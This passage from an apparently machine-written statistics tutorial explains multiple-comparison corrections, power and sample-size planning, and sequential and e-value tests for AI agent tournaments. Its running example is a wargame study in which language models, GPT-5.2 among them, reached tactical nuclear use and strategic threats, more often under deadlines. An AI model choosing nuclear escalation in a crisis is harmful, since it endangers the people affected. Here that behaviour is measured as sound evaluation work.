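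| Behaviour | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing | 0.004 | 0.010, yes | 0.010, yes | 0.010, yes |
| Breaking agreements | 0.011 | 0.010, no | 0.0125, yes | 0.020, yes |
| Making threats | 0.028 | 0.010, no | 0.0167, no | 0.030, yes |
| Striking first | 0.045 | 0.010, no | 0.025, no | 0.040, no |
| Refusing concessions | 0.420 | 0.010, no | 0.050, no | 0.050, no |

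The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/5 = 0.01. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the familywise error rate is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. This holds whether or not the tests are independent, although Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) say in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that the correction implicitly assumes independence.

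*Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5. If it is below that threshold, the method declares that difference real and compares the next smallest p-value with 0.05/4, then the next with 0.05/3, and so on until one is not below its threshold. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, proved that this keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, whichever of the hypotheses are true. To see why, suppose that three of the five differences are not real. When the method first declares one of those three real, it has declared at most two others, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three p-values falls below 0.05/3 is at most 5%. Holm's method therefore gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never declares fewer differences, so there is little reason to use plain Bonferroni for testing.

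The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* controls the false discovery rate. It compares the *i*-th smallest of the *m* p-values with a threshold of *i* × 0.05/*m* and finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. It then declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds. Its usual guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related in certain ways. Tournaments can violate this requirement because one agent's win is another's loss. A stricter version, which allows any dependence, also divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. In the example, only bluffing remains significant under this version.

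Holm's method suits a confirmatory safety claim, such as a published statement that one model deceives more than another, because a single false claim could mislead a buyer or regulator. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an exploratory screen that picks behaviours for further testing, since most of the false leads will be found when those behaviours are tested in new games. A screen for dangerous behaviour may reasonably allow even more false alarms, because missing a real danger can do more harm than running a few extra games.

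### Which comparisons count

Most AI evaluations don't correct for multiple comparisons because they don't use statistical tests at all. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so at most 16.0% corrected for multiple comparisons. Company reports are often no clearer about uncertainty. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* names a report from METR, an independent evaluator, as the only one its author had seen with 95% intervals as error bars. Payne reports no significance tests or intervals.

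Researchers who correct for multiple comparisons have to decide which tests to include, and that choice can change which results count as significant. The correction should cover every comparison that the researcher might have reported, not only the ones in the paper. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models on a general knowledge test. Only the eight gaps between neighbours matter for the order, but the library applies Holm's method to all 36 pairs, and three of the eight gaps are not significant after this correction. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), an experiment on how language models turn written theories into code, registered a correction for all 20 of its tests. Three tests had p-values below 0.05, but only one remained significant after the correction.

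Correcting for a narrower group of comparisons can be reasonable if the researcher discloses it and limits the conclusions to match. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots, corrects its word-level tests within each comparison but not across nine domains and several models. It therefore calls patterns across domains descriptive.

In Payne's tournament, the strongest result on deadlines was that GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use more often in games with a deadline (p = 0.003). Testing all three models at all four thresholds takes 12 tests, and multiplying by 12 to correct for this raises the p-value to 0.036. That is still below 0.05, but only if GPT-5.2's game against itself counts as two independent appearances. Without that game, the p-value is 0.018 before the correction and 0.22 after it.

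Some conclusions remain borderline even after careful analysis. Mandujano Reyes compared six small models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. Under another defensible model, one of those three just missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. It is reasonable to treat the evidence for this pair as moderate, since the different results don't mean that one of the analyses is wrong.

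### Why short series pay more

Corrections make significance especially hard to reach in small tournaments because the possible p-values are far apart. The lowest possible p-value in a six-game series is 0.031, but Bonferroni requires 0.017 for three series, so even a 6–0 sweep would not be significant. The winner needs a 7–0 sweep with three pairs and a 12–0 sweep with 55 pairs. *SWE-Duel* had 55 pairs but only 50 matches in total.

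The Bonferroni correction is often stricter than necessary because it assumes that every test has a full 5% chance of a false positive, and many discrete tests have a smaller chance. In the same 12 tests of Payne's data, Claude and Gemini reached nuclear signalling in all 14 of their appearances, so a test of whether a deadline changed that rate could never be significant. Given the totals, seven of the 12 tests could not have reached the 5% level however the events were split between the two conditions. In 1990 the statistician Robert Tarone showed that researchers can exclude tests that have no chance of passing the corrected threshold when they count the tests to correct for. Excluding these seven raises the threshold from 0.05/12, or about 0.004, to 0.05/5, or 0.01.

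*Permutation methods* go further by using the joint distribution of all the tests. The researcher shuffles the condition labels many times, each time recalculating every test and recording the smallest p-value. A test's corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the test's original p-value. This accounts for tests that overlap or can't reach low p-values. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves under general conditions that such methods can proceed step by step, as Holm's does, and still control the familywise error rate.

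Payne's deadline results are few enough that we can do this exactly. When we compare win rates within each series, the change has a p-value of 0.05 for Claude, 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and 1 for Gemini. The Bonferroni correction raises the first two to 0.15. There are 20 × 20 × 6 = 2,400 ways to reassign the deadline labels within the three series, and in 180 of them at least one model's p-value is 0.05 or lower, so the corrected p-value is 180/2,400, or 0.075. This is half the Bonferroni figure because Claude's and GPT-5.2's results share six games and their p-values tend to be low together, while Gemini's p-value can't go below 0.5.

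No correction for multiple comparisons can fix p-values that were too low to begin with. *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training agents to play *Magic: The Gathering* with five decks. With one deck, the agents won 25.6% and 20.6% of their games, and the p-value was 0.0001, or 0.0005 after Holm's correction. But the comparison used only two random seeds. If one agent does better on both seeds, it will also do better in every bootstrap resample of them, which would explain the tiny p-value. A sign test on two seeds can't give a p-value below 0.5. The researchers sensibly call their p-values exploratory.

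### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman and colleagues object to the whole approach of guarding against false positives. They argue that real effects are almost never exactly zero, so it is more useful to ask how often a researcher gets the direction of a difference wrong. This argument has some force for tournaments, since two different models are very unlikely to be exactly equal in strength.

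Their alternative is the partial pooling of a hierarchical model, which in a tournament would pull the agents' estimated strengths towards the average. Write *s* for the standard error of each agent's estimate and τ for the standard deviation of the true strengths. The estimated difference between two agents becomes

τ² / (τ² + *s*²) × the raw difference,

and the number of standard errors between them falls by a factor of √(1 + *s*²/τ²). With a small τ, few differences look convincing, and with a large one, little changes. A classical correction, by contrast, keeps the estimates where they are and widens the intervals.

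Gelman and colleagues tested this on simulated coaching programmes in eight schools, where the true effects varied much less than the estimates did. Each run had 28 comparisons between schools. Ordinary uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of runs, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. The significant differences were in the right direction only 63% of the time with the ordinary tests and 89% of the time with the model. The drawback was that the model found far fewer differences. The simulation also favoured the model because the true effects came from a normal distribution, as the model assumes.

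In Payne's tournament, Claude's lead over Gemini is 163 Elo points before shrinkage. It falls to about 130 points if τ is 1 on the log-odds scale and to about 80 if τ is 0.5. We can't tell from the data which value is right. The three fitted scores vary about as much as those of identical agents would, so the simplest estimate of τ is zero, which would shrink the lead to zero.

The hierarchical model also gives no guaranteed limit on false positives. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice, note that Bayesian probabilities are only as good as the model and prior behind them. If nine agents are alike and the tenth is unusually dangerous, a model that assumes they are all similar will underestimate the tenth's danger. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is simplest when there is no prior reason to expect one effect to be larger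 than another, and that it is harder to apply when the comparisons involve several outcomes, treatments and subgroups. A tournament with several agents, conditions and behaviours has that structure. Shrinkage is a good way to estimate many strengths at once, but a claim that requires a stated error rate still needs a test that provides it.

### Choices that never appear in the paper

A researcher who runs only one test can still face a multiple comparisons problem if different data would have led to a different test. Gelman and colleagues discuss a 2007 study that found very attractive parents had more daughters (p = 0.015). The survey rated attractiveness from 1 to 5, and the study compared people rated 5 with everyone else. It could equally have compared those rated 4 or 5 with the rest, or used another wave of the survey. Gelman and colleagues count 20 plausible comparisons, which would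 lower the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025. They accept that a classical correction makes sense in this case because real differences in sex ratios are tiny.

The choice of threshold matters just as much for GPT-5.2's escalation. These are the results for its 14 appearances, including self-play.

| GPT-5.2 reached at least | Open-ended | Deadline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 5 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 0.43 |
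| Tactical nuclear use | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 0.003 |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 0 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 0.031 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 0.47 |

Payne reports all four thresholds, so readers can see that tactical use gives the most striking contrast. If he had published only that row, readers could not have known how many others he had examined. Choosing whether to count self-play, or whether to measure peaks or averages, gives a researcher more chances to find a low p-value, even with no intention to mislead.

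*Preregistration* addresses this by publicly recording the choices before the first game. For a tournament, the record should list the model versions, prompts and scenarios, and one primary comparison with its behaviour, threshold and test. It should also include the number of games, how to treat draws, crashes and self-play, and whether anyone will check the results during play. The primary comparison can then use the full 5% level. If Payne had registered GPT-5.2's tactical use in games against other models as the primary comparison, its p-value of 0.018 would have needed no correction. The researcher can still explore other comparisons, but has to label them as exploratory or correct for them. The researcher can also register several comparisons in a fixed order and test each at the full 5% level, stopping after the first that is not significant.

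Evidence from psychology suggests that advance commitment changes what researchers report. Patra and Jha cite a comparison between standard articles and Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, but selective reporting probably causes much of it.

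Preregistration doesn't remove confounding or make a small sample larger. Payne's games have already been played, so it's too late to preregister them, but they suggest a precise prediction to register for new games. The prediction is that adding a deadline to the same scenario makes GPT-5.2 more likely to reach tactical nuclear use.

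## How many games are needed?

A researcher who registers a prediction about deadlines also has to decide how many games to play. The right number depends mainly on how large a difference the researcher wants to detect. Six games are too few for almost any question, because they give only an 18% chance of detecting a true win rate of 75%.

Suppose the plan is to run the sign test on *n* decisive games, and one agent's true win rate is *p*. If the agents were equal, the observed win rate would have a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, so the result is significant when it is more than 1.96 × 0.5/√*n* away from 50%. The observed rate actually varies around *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In a normal distribution, 80% of the values lie above a point 0.842 standard deviations below the mean. For 80% power, *p* must therefore be that far beyond the threshold:

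*p* − 0.5 = 1.96 × 0.5/√*n* + 0.842 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = [(0.98 + 0.842 √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]².

| True win rate | Elo lead | Decisive games, by the formula | Decisive games, by the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 783 | 786 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 | 199 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 | 49 |
| 80% | 241 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 382 | 10 | 12 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of games needed. At the $35.51 that Game Arena paid per poker contest, detecting a 60% win rate would cost about $6,900, and detecting a 55% win rate about $27,800. These figures are for one pair of agents and exclude draws. If half the games are drawn, the series has to be twice as long. With three pairs and a Bonferroni correction, detecting a 60% win rate takes about 259 games per pair, or 777 in all.

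*Foresight Arena* (2026), a competition in which AI agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets, publishes a table of how many forecasts it needs to detect a given edge over the market. An edge of 0.02 takes 348 forecasts, or about 50 rounds of seven markets, and an edge of 0.01 takes four times as many. The calculation treats the seven markets in a round as independent, so the competition would need more rounds if the markets' outcomes are related.

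The last column of the table differs from the formula because wins come in whole numbers. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in its statistics handbook, also uses the normal approximation and notes that the true distribution is binomial. In a short series, an extra game can lower the power. If an agent's true win rate is 80%, the exact test has 67% power with 19 games, 80% with 20 and 77% with 21, because a significant result requires 15 wins out of 20 but 16 out of 21. The exact power is worth calculating for a series of fewer than about 50 games.

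### What weak studies do to published results

If an agent's true win rate is 60%, it sweeps a six-game series 4.7% of the time, and its weaker opponent sweeps 0.4% of the time. Only a sweep is statistically significant, so the power is about 5%. If many researchers ran such series and published only the significant ones, every published win rate would be 100%, and about 8% of them would belong to the weaker agent.

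Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call a significant result in the wrong direction a *Type S* (sign) error and an overestimate of an effect's size a *Type M* (magnitude) error. They measure Type M error by the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. In the six-game series, the true win rate of 60% is 10 points from even and every significant estimate is 50 points from even, so the ratio is 5. Here is how longer series compare at the same true win rate.

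| Games | Lowest significant win rate | Power | Winner's average win rate, if significant | Significant results favouring the weaker agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 8% |
| 20 | 75% | 13% | 78% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 66% | 24% | 69% | 0.1% |
| 199 | 57% | 80% | 61% | almost none |

The exaggeration ratio is still 1.9 with 50 games. Simulated t-tests in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2014) gave a similar ratio of 1.8 at 22% power. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and that wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%. In the study of attractive parents and their daughters, which they revisit, if the true difference had been a full percentage point, a significant result would have overstated it eightfold on average and had the wrong sign 19% of the time.

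These calculations require a guess at the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin warn against basing that guess on a small study's own results. Claude won 67% of its games in Payne's tournament, and a researcher who assumed that this was its true win rate would plan a follow-up of about 70 games. If the true rate is 60%, 70 games would give only about 36% power.

Daniël Lakens and colleagues dispute the value of Type S and Type M errors in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026). They would replace Type S errors with a test of whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum. Instead of Type M errors, they prefer to report the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant, or to correct the estimate for bias. Gelman seems partly to agree, since Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, cites him as saying that he would not use these calculations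 in practice. For a tournament, the critical effect size is easier to report because it requires no guess about the agents' true strengths. In a six-game series, it is a 100% win rate.

### Interactions take several times as many games

Payne's warning that deadlines change some models more than others is a claim about an interaction. Suppose two agents play *N* games in total against the same opponent, with *N*/4 games for each combination of agent and deadline condition. Write σ for the standard deviation of a single result. The deadline's average effect compares two halves of the data, so its standard error is

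√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

The interaction is a difference of differences, which combines four averages of *N*/4 games each:

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*.

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many games. Detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. For yes-or-no behaviour, σ is at most 0.5, and detecting an average effect of 20 percentage points takes about 196 games. Detecting an interaction of 20 points takes about 785 games, and one of 10 points about 3,140.

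The factor of 16 comes from Gelman's 2018 blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. The post also shows that a study with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half that size, and that significant estimates of the interaction are more than three times too large on average.

The likely size of an interaction relative to the average effect depends on the subject. In a 2023 follow-up of the same name, Gelman works through the alternatives. If a deadline raises one agent's rate of nuclear use by 25 points and another's by 15, the average effect is 20 and the interaction is 10, so detecting the interaction takes 16 times as many games as detecting the average effect. If the increases are 30 and 10, it takes 4 times as many. If they are 40 and 0, the interaction is twice the average effect and takes no more games to detect.

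A tournament often begins with a finding about one agent, and the number of games it needs can then be compared with the number needed to study that agent alone. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if the first study used 100 observations and the effect is 70% smaller in a second group, a study of both groups needs 800 to detect the difference. By the same reasoning, if a deadline makes GPT-5.2 escalate but has no effect on Claude, showing the difference takes four times as many games as showing the effect on GPT-5.2. If the deadline affects Claude 30% as much as GPT-5.2, showing the difference takes eight times as many.

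The factor of four also appears within a single series. Showing that an agent with a 60% win rate is stronger than its opponent takes about 194 games, but showing that its win rate drops by 10 points under a deadline takes about 780.

### Ruling out a rare behaviour

A safety researcher may want to show that an agent does something dangerous in fewer than 1% of games. The equation behind the upper bound on Claude's clean record, with the rate set at 1%, gives the number of games:

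*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The researcher therefore needs 299 games without an occurrence to rule out a 1% rate. Ruling out a 5% rate takes 59 such games, and ruling out a 10% rate takes 29. If the behaviour occurs once, ruling out a 1% rate takes 473 games, provided the researcher planned for that possibility before the games began.

An agent is likely to pass such a test only if its true rate of misbehavior is well below 1%. An agent that misbehaves in 0.5% of games has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 games without an incident, and at 0.1% the chance is 74%. The games must also be independent, so replaying the same few scenarios 299 times is not enough.

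### Choosing a width instead of a threshold

Power calculations require a guess about the true difference and reduce the result to whether it is significant. A researcher can instead choose how precisely to estimate the win rate. For a 95% interval that extends *h* on either side of the estimate, the number of games is

*n* = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*) / *h*² ≤ 0.96/*h*².

The upper limit holds because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25. The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Precision-Based Sample Size Calculations* recommends assuming this worst case when nothing is known about the true rates. An interval of plus or minus 20 percentage points then takes 25 games, 10 points takes 97, and 5 points takes 385.

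Planning for a target interval width makes the study informative whatever the result, but the researcher still has to decide what width would be useful. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision, and a researcher can choose the width in the same way. If a company would switch agents only for a win rate above 60%, an interval of plus or minus 20 points will seldom show whether it should switch.

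It also helps to report how small an effect a completed study could reliably have detected. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), language models wrote the software through which they played unfamiliar video games, then revised it twice. Over 27 independent attempts, the revisions raised the average score by 2.8 points on games held back from development, with an interval from −1.4 to 7.4. The paper also states that the design had 80% power only for changes of about 6.5 points or more, so readers can see that the study could easily have missed a useful gain of 3 or 4 points.

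### More scenarios or more repeats?

When games on the same scenario tend to have similar results, a game on a new scenario adds more precision than a replay of an old one. If a new scenario requires no more resources than a replay, every game should use a different scenario.

Scenarios do cost something, because somebody has to write and check them. If preparing one costs as much as running *c* games, the best number of games per scenario is

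*m* = √(*c*(1 − *r*)/*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between games in the same scenario. With *r* at 0.3 and *c* at 10, this is about five.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary when the tasks stay the same. They ran three models with two harnesses at two temperature settings. Each of the 12 configurations attempted the same 500 software problems ten times, 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one example, two runs at temperature zero had identical reasoning for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then diverged, and only one solved the problem.

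To detect a difference Δ between two agents whose scores have a standard deviation σ between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues derive the number of runs per agent as

*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) σ/Δ]².

With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Each run covers all 500 problems, so even the 2-point comparison requires 9,000 attempts across the two agents.

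The formula assumes that σ is already known. It gives two runs per agent to detect a 5-point improvement, but a researcher who had to estimate σ from those four runs would have only about 45% power. The formula also assumes a fixed set of problems. For an agent that solves about 34% of them, choosing a different 500 problems would add a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points, which more reruns would not reduce.

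*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied that second kind of variation. One of its benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, creates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much one model's score varied between draws.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points |
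| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points |

All four designs use 100 problems, but the last is more than three times as imprecise as the first. Ordinary confidence intervals were equally wide for all four. With ten templates, a 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74, so extra problems from each template added little. With 20 templates, increasing the number of problems per template from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

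The second benchmark was the set of 500 software problems from 12 code repositories that Bjarnason and colleagues used. Across 129 published submissions, problems from the same repository had a typical correlation of only 0.03. Even so, 40 problems from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Crisis scenarios could resemble either benchmark, and the right design for a wargame depends on which one they resemble.

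When the correlation is modest, the exact split between scenarios and repeats may matter little. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, calculates 97% power both for 50 matched sets of cases with two runs each (100 model calls per condition) and for 36 sets with three runs each (108 calls).

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that one run per task can estimate a score well, but only repeats can show whether another run would agree. With a budget of 1,100 outputs, they ran 880 coding tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. Their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. That gain applies to estimating the average over a fixed grid of tasks and planned runs. To generalize to new scenarios, one game in each is enough for a valid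 interval, because the spread between results already includes variation between scenarios and between runs.

Researchers who run out of scenarios can vary the wording of the ones they have. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance in scores on a general knowledge test. Its planned budget therefore went first to adding questions and then, when none were left, to new versions of the prompt.

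### Pilot studies and earlier results

Planning requires values for σ or *r*, which usually come from a pilot. Jarmak repeats a recommendation to use at least 20 pilot runs to estimate a standard deviation, plus a margin. The margin should be generous even with 20 runs. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate. The required number of games grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the study might need anywhere from 58% to 213% of the planned number.

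A pilot is an even worse guide to the size of an effect. In one of Jarmak's tests of coding agents, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a single run of five tasks, mostly because of a 0.3 lead on one task. After three new runs of each, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task had disappeared.

Estimating *r* requires many scenarios, not just many games. Qiu used pilots to predict how much concentrating problems on ten templates would increase the standard deviation. Predictions from pilots with six source questions mostly ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high, while those from pilots with 15 ranged from 11% too low to 16% too high. A pilot using Payne's seven scenarios would be close to the smaller size. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a related warning that using a small pilot to decide which tasks to repeat more often can be less efficient than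 repeating all tasks equally.

Earlier results can replace a pilot. On the software problems, three previous submissions predicted the loss of precision for a typical new submission almost as well as ten did. On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot took 2,560 model calls and the evaluation itself only 1,600, so a pilot is worthwhile only if several evaluations will use it.

When a design is too complicated for a formula, a researcher can simulate the planned experiment many times with an assumed effect and count how often the analysis detects it. McMillan did this for the study of coding agents' instruction files and found that 50 runs per condition gave at least 98% power to detect a 15-point change in compliance, but only 70% power to detect a 10-point change due to file length. The simulation has to match the real design. An earlier version of *AgentFairBench* simulated one run per case when the experiment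 used two or three, so its power estimates were far too low.

### When the budget allows only 20 games

With 20 games, the most important decision is to ask only one question. If a single pair of agents plays all 20, the exact test has an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 80%. If three pairs play seven games each, the chance of detecting that win rate in any one pair is 21%, even before a correction for multiple comparisons. Twenty games are too few for a full ranking unless the agents differ enormously. Sequential designs can lower the expected number of games, but small differences still take many games to detect.

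Playing ten scenarios twice each, with the seats swapped, is a better use of 20 games than playing one scenario 20 times. Recording a graded outcome, such as the highest rung an agent chose, usually retains more information than recording only a win or a loss. With ten pairs of results, a paired t-test has 80% power to detect an average difference of about one standard deviation of the paired differences.

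Twenty games can also show that a behaviour is possible, since one clear example is enough. An agent that does something in 10% of games has an 88% chance of doing it at least once in 20 games. If the behaviour never appears in 20 games, that rules out only rates above 14%.

A small tournament can also detect changes in behaviour as large as GPT-5.2's apparent response to deadlines. Suppose a follow-up played ten scenarios once with a deadline and once without, and counted how often GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use. If the true rates were 90% and 20%, Fisher's exact test would detect the difference 84% of the time, but if they were 80% and 40%, it would miss the difference in about three studies out of four.

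## May a tournament stop early or choose its next match?

Sample-size formulas assume that the researcher plays every planned game and then runs one test. When a single game can cost $35, a researcher may want to check the score along the way and stop once one agent looks stronger. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*. It makes ordinary p-values wrong, because every check is another chance for the result to cross the significance threshold by luck.

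Suppose two equal agents play up to 20 games, and the researcher runs the sign test after each one and stops at the first p-value below 5%. Stopping this way produces a false winner in 10.7% of series, compared with 4.1% for a single test after the 20th game. With no limit on the number of games, the procedure would eventually produce a false winner every time.

In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated the same mistake on a poker leaderboard. They took 71,439 hands played by 15 agents built on language models and shifted each agent's results to average zero, so that no agent had a real advantage. From this pool they drew 2,000 simulated leaderboard entries of 5,000 hands each. For each entry, they recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped when it first excluded zero. This produced a false claim for 61% of the entries, and half of those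 claims came within the first 59 hands. Limiting the entries to 1,000 hands lowered the rate only to 51%, because most false claims occur early, when the estimates are noisiest.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a check after every game. In his *sequential probability ratio test*, the researcher names two possible win rates, *p*₀ and *p*₁, and keeps track of how much more probable the results are under *p*₁ than under *p*₀:

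ratio = (*p*₁/*p*₀)^wins × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))^losses.

Play continues while the ratio stays between β/(1 − α) and (1 − β)/α. The researcher accepts *p*₁ if the ratio rises above that range and *p*₀ if it falls below. The chance of wrongly accepting *p*₁ is then about α, and the chance of wrongly accepting *p*₀ is about β.

For a test of a 50% win rate against 75%, with α at 5% and β at 20%, the limits on the likelihood ratio are 0.21 and 16. Each win multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each loss by 0.5, so seven wins or three losses in a row at the start end the series. Wald's approximations give an average length of about 9 games if the agents are equal and 15 if the true win rate is 75%. The real averages are slightly higher because the ratio overshoots its limits. A one-sided test of fixed length needs 23 games for the same error rates. A sequential series can run well past 23 games,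 so it saves games only on average.

Chess programmers use this test to decide whether a change to an engine makes it stronger. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a generalised version, which fills in any unknown quantity with the value that best fits the results under each hypothesis. The draw rate is one such unknown. The code in Debian's *SPRT.cpp* estimates it from the games and then adds up the evidence from all three outcomes:

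log ratio = wins × log(*w*₁/*w*₀) + losses × log(*l*₁/*l*₀) + draws × log(*d*₁/*d*₀),

where *w*, *l* and *d* are the chances of each outcome under the two hypotheses.

The hypotheses have to suit the difference the researcher expects. In the forum thread *sprt and margin of error*, a user described a match between the engine Komodo and a copy that looked ahead one move less. The test used Stockfish's settings, which compare a change worth −1.5 Elo points with one worth +4.5. It stopped only at 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, long after the result was obvious. Those two hypotheses predict almost the same results, so each win raises the likelihood ratio by only about 2%. Linscott replied that the settings were meant for small improvements and that a tester expecting 60 or 70 points would choose others.

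### Betting against equality

A newer family of methods treats a test as a series of bets. The researcher starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the agents are equal. A bet on a 75% win rate multiplies the stake by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss. If the agents are equal, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. A large stake is therefore evidence that the agents are not equal.

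The stake is an *e-value*, which Brannath and Fischer (2026) define in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, a stake in fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. A researcher who declares a difference only when the stake reaches 20 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 5%, however often they check and whenever they stop. The multipliers are the same as in Wald's test, and Brannath and Fischer show that removing the lower limit from Wald's test gives this one.

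Seven straight wins raise the stake to 17.1 and eight raise it to 25.6, so it takes eight to pass the threshold. The table compares the bet with a one-sided test whose length the researcher fixed in advance.

| Losses | Wins needed, fixed length | Wins needed, bet on 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |

A researcher who doesn't want to name the likely winner in advance can spread the stake evenly over every win rate from 0% to 100%. After *w* wins in *n* games, it is then worth

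2ⁿ / [(*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *w*)].

This also takes eight straight wins, compared with six in the two-sided sign test. With three pairs of agents and a Bonferroni correction, the threshold rises from 20 to 60, and a sweep needs ten games, compared with seven in the sign test with the same correction.

Requiring those extra wins leaves the researcher free to continue a series as well as to stop it. Claude's 5–1 series against Gemini in Payne's tournament is worth 1.5 with the evenly spread stake, which is very weak evidence, but another laboratory could add games between the same two agents. Six more straight wins for Claude would raise that value to 26. It would not be valid to add games to a disappointing series and rerun the sign test.

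Part of this disadvantage arises because the test doesn't use all of its permitted error rate. Wins come in whole numbers, so the stake always overshoots 20, and the actual false positive rate is below 5%. Brannath and Fischer point out that medical statisticians design flexible trials to use the whole permitted error rate, while e-values usually give up some of it to keep the option to continue.

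The size of the bet matters too. If the true win rate is 75%, the bet on 75% takes between 23 and 26 games on average to reach 20. If the true rate is below about 63%, losses shrink the stake faster than wins grow it, and the researcher will probably never detect the difference. If the true rate is 60%, a bet on 60%, with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, would reach 20 in about 150 games on average.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses the 75% bet to decide whether an AI agent should keep a change to its own instructions. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the bet counts only those that exactly one version gets right. In one experiment, where only one change was useful, agents that kept every change with a higher score made three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those did not help. Agents using the betting rule kept only the useful change. The 5% limit applies to each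 proposed change separately, not to the whole run.

### Intervals that stay valid

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each game, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value:

P(the interval after game *t* contains the true value, for every *t*) ≥ 95%.

An ordinary 95% interval guarantees this only for a single sample size chosen in advance. To build a confidence sequence, the researcher bets against every possible win rate at once and keeps each rate for which the stake is still below 20 times its starting value. With the stake spread evenly, Claude's 8–4 record gives an interval of 27% to 94%, compared with 39% to 86% for the Wilson interval. The confidence sequence is 20 points wider, but the researcher can check it after every game and stop whenever it is narrow enough.

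### Taking the luck out of a result

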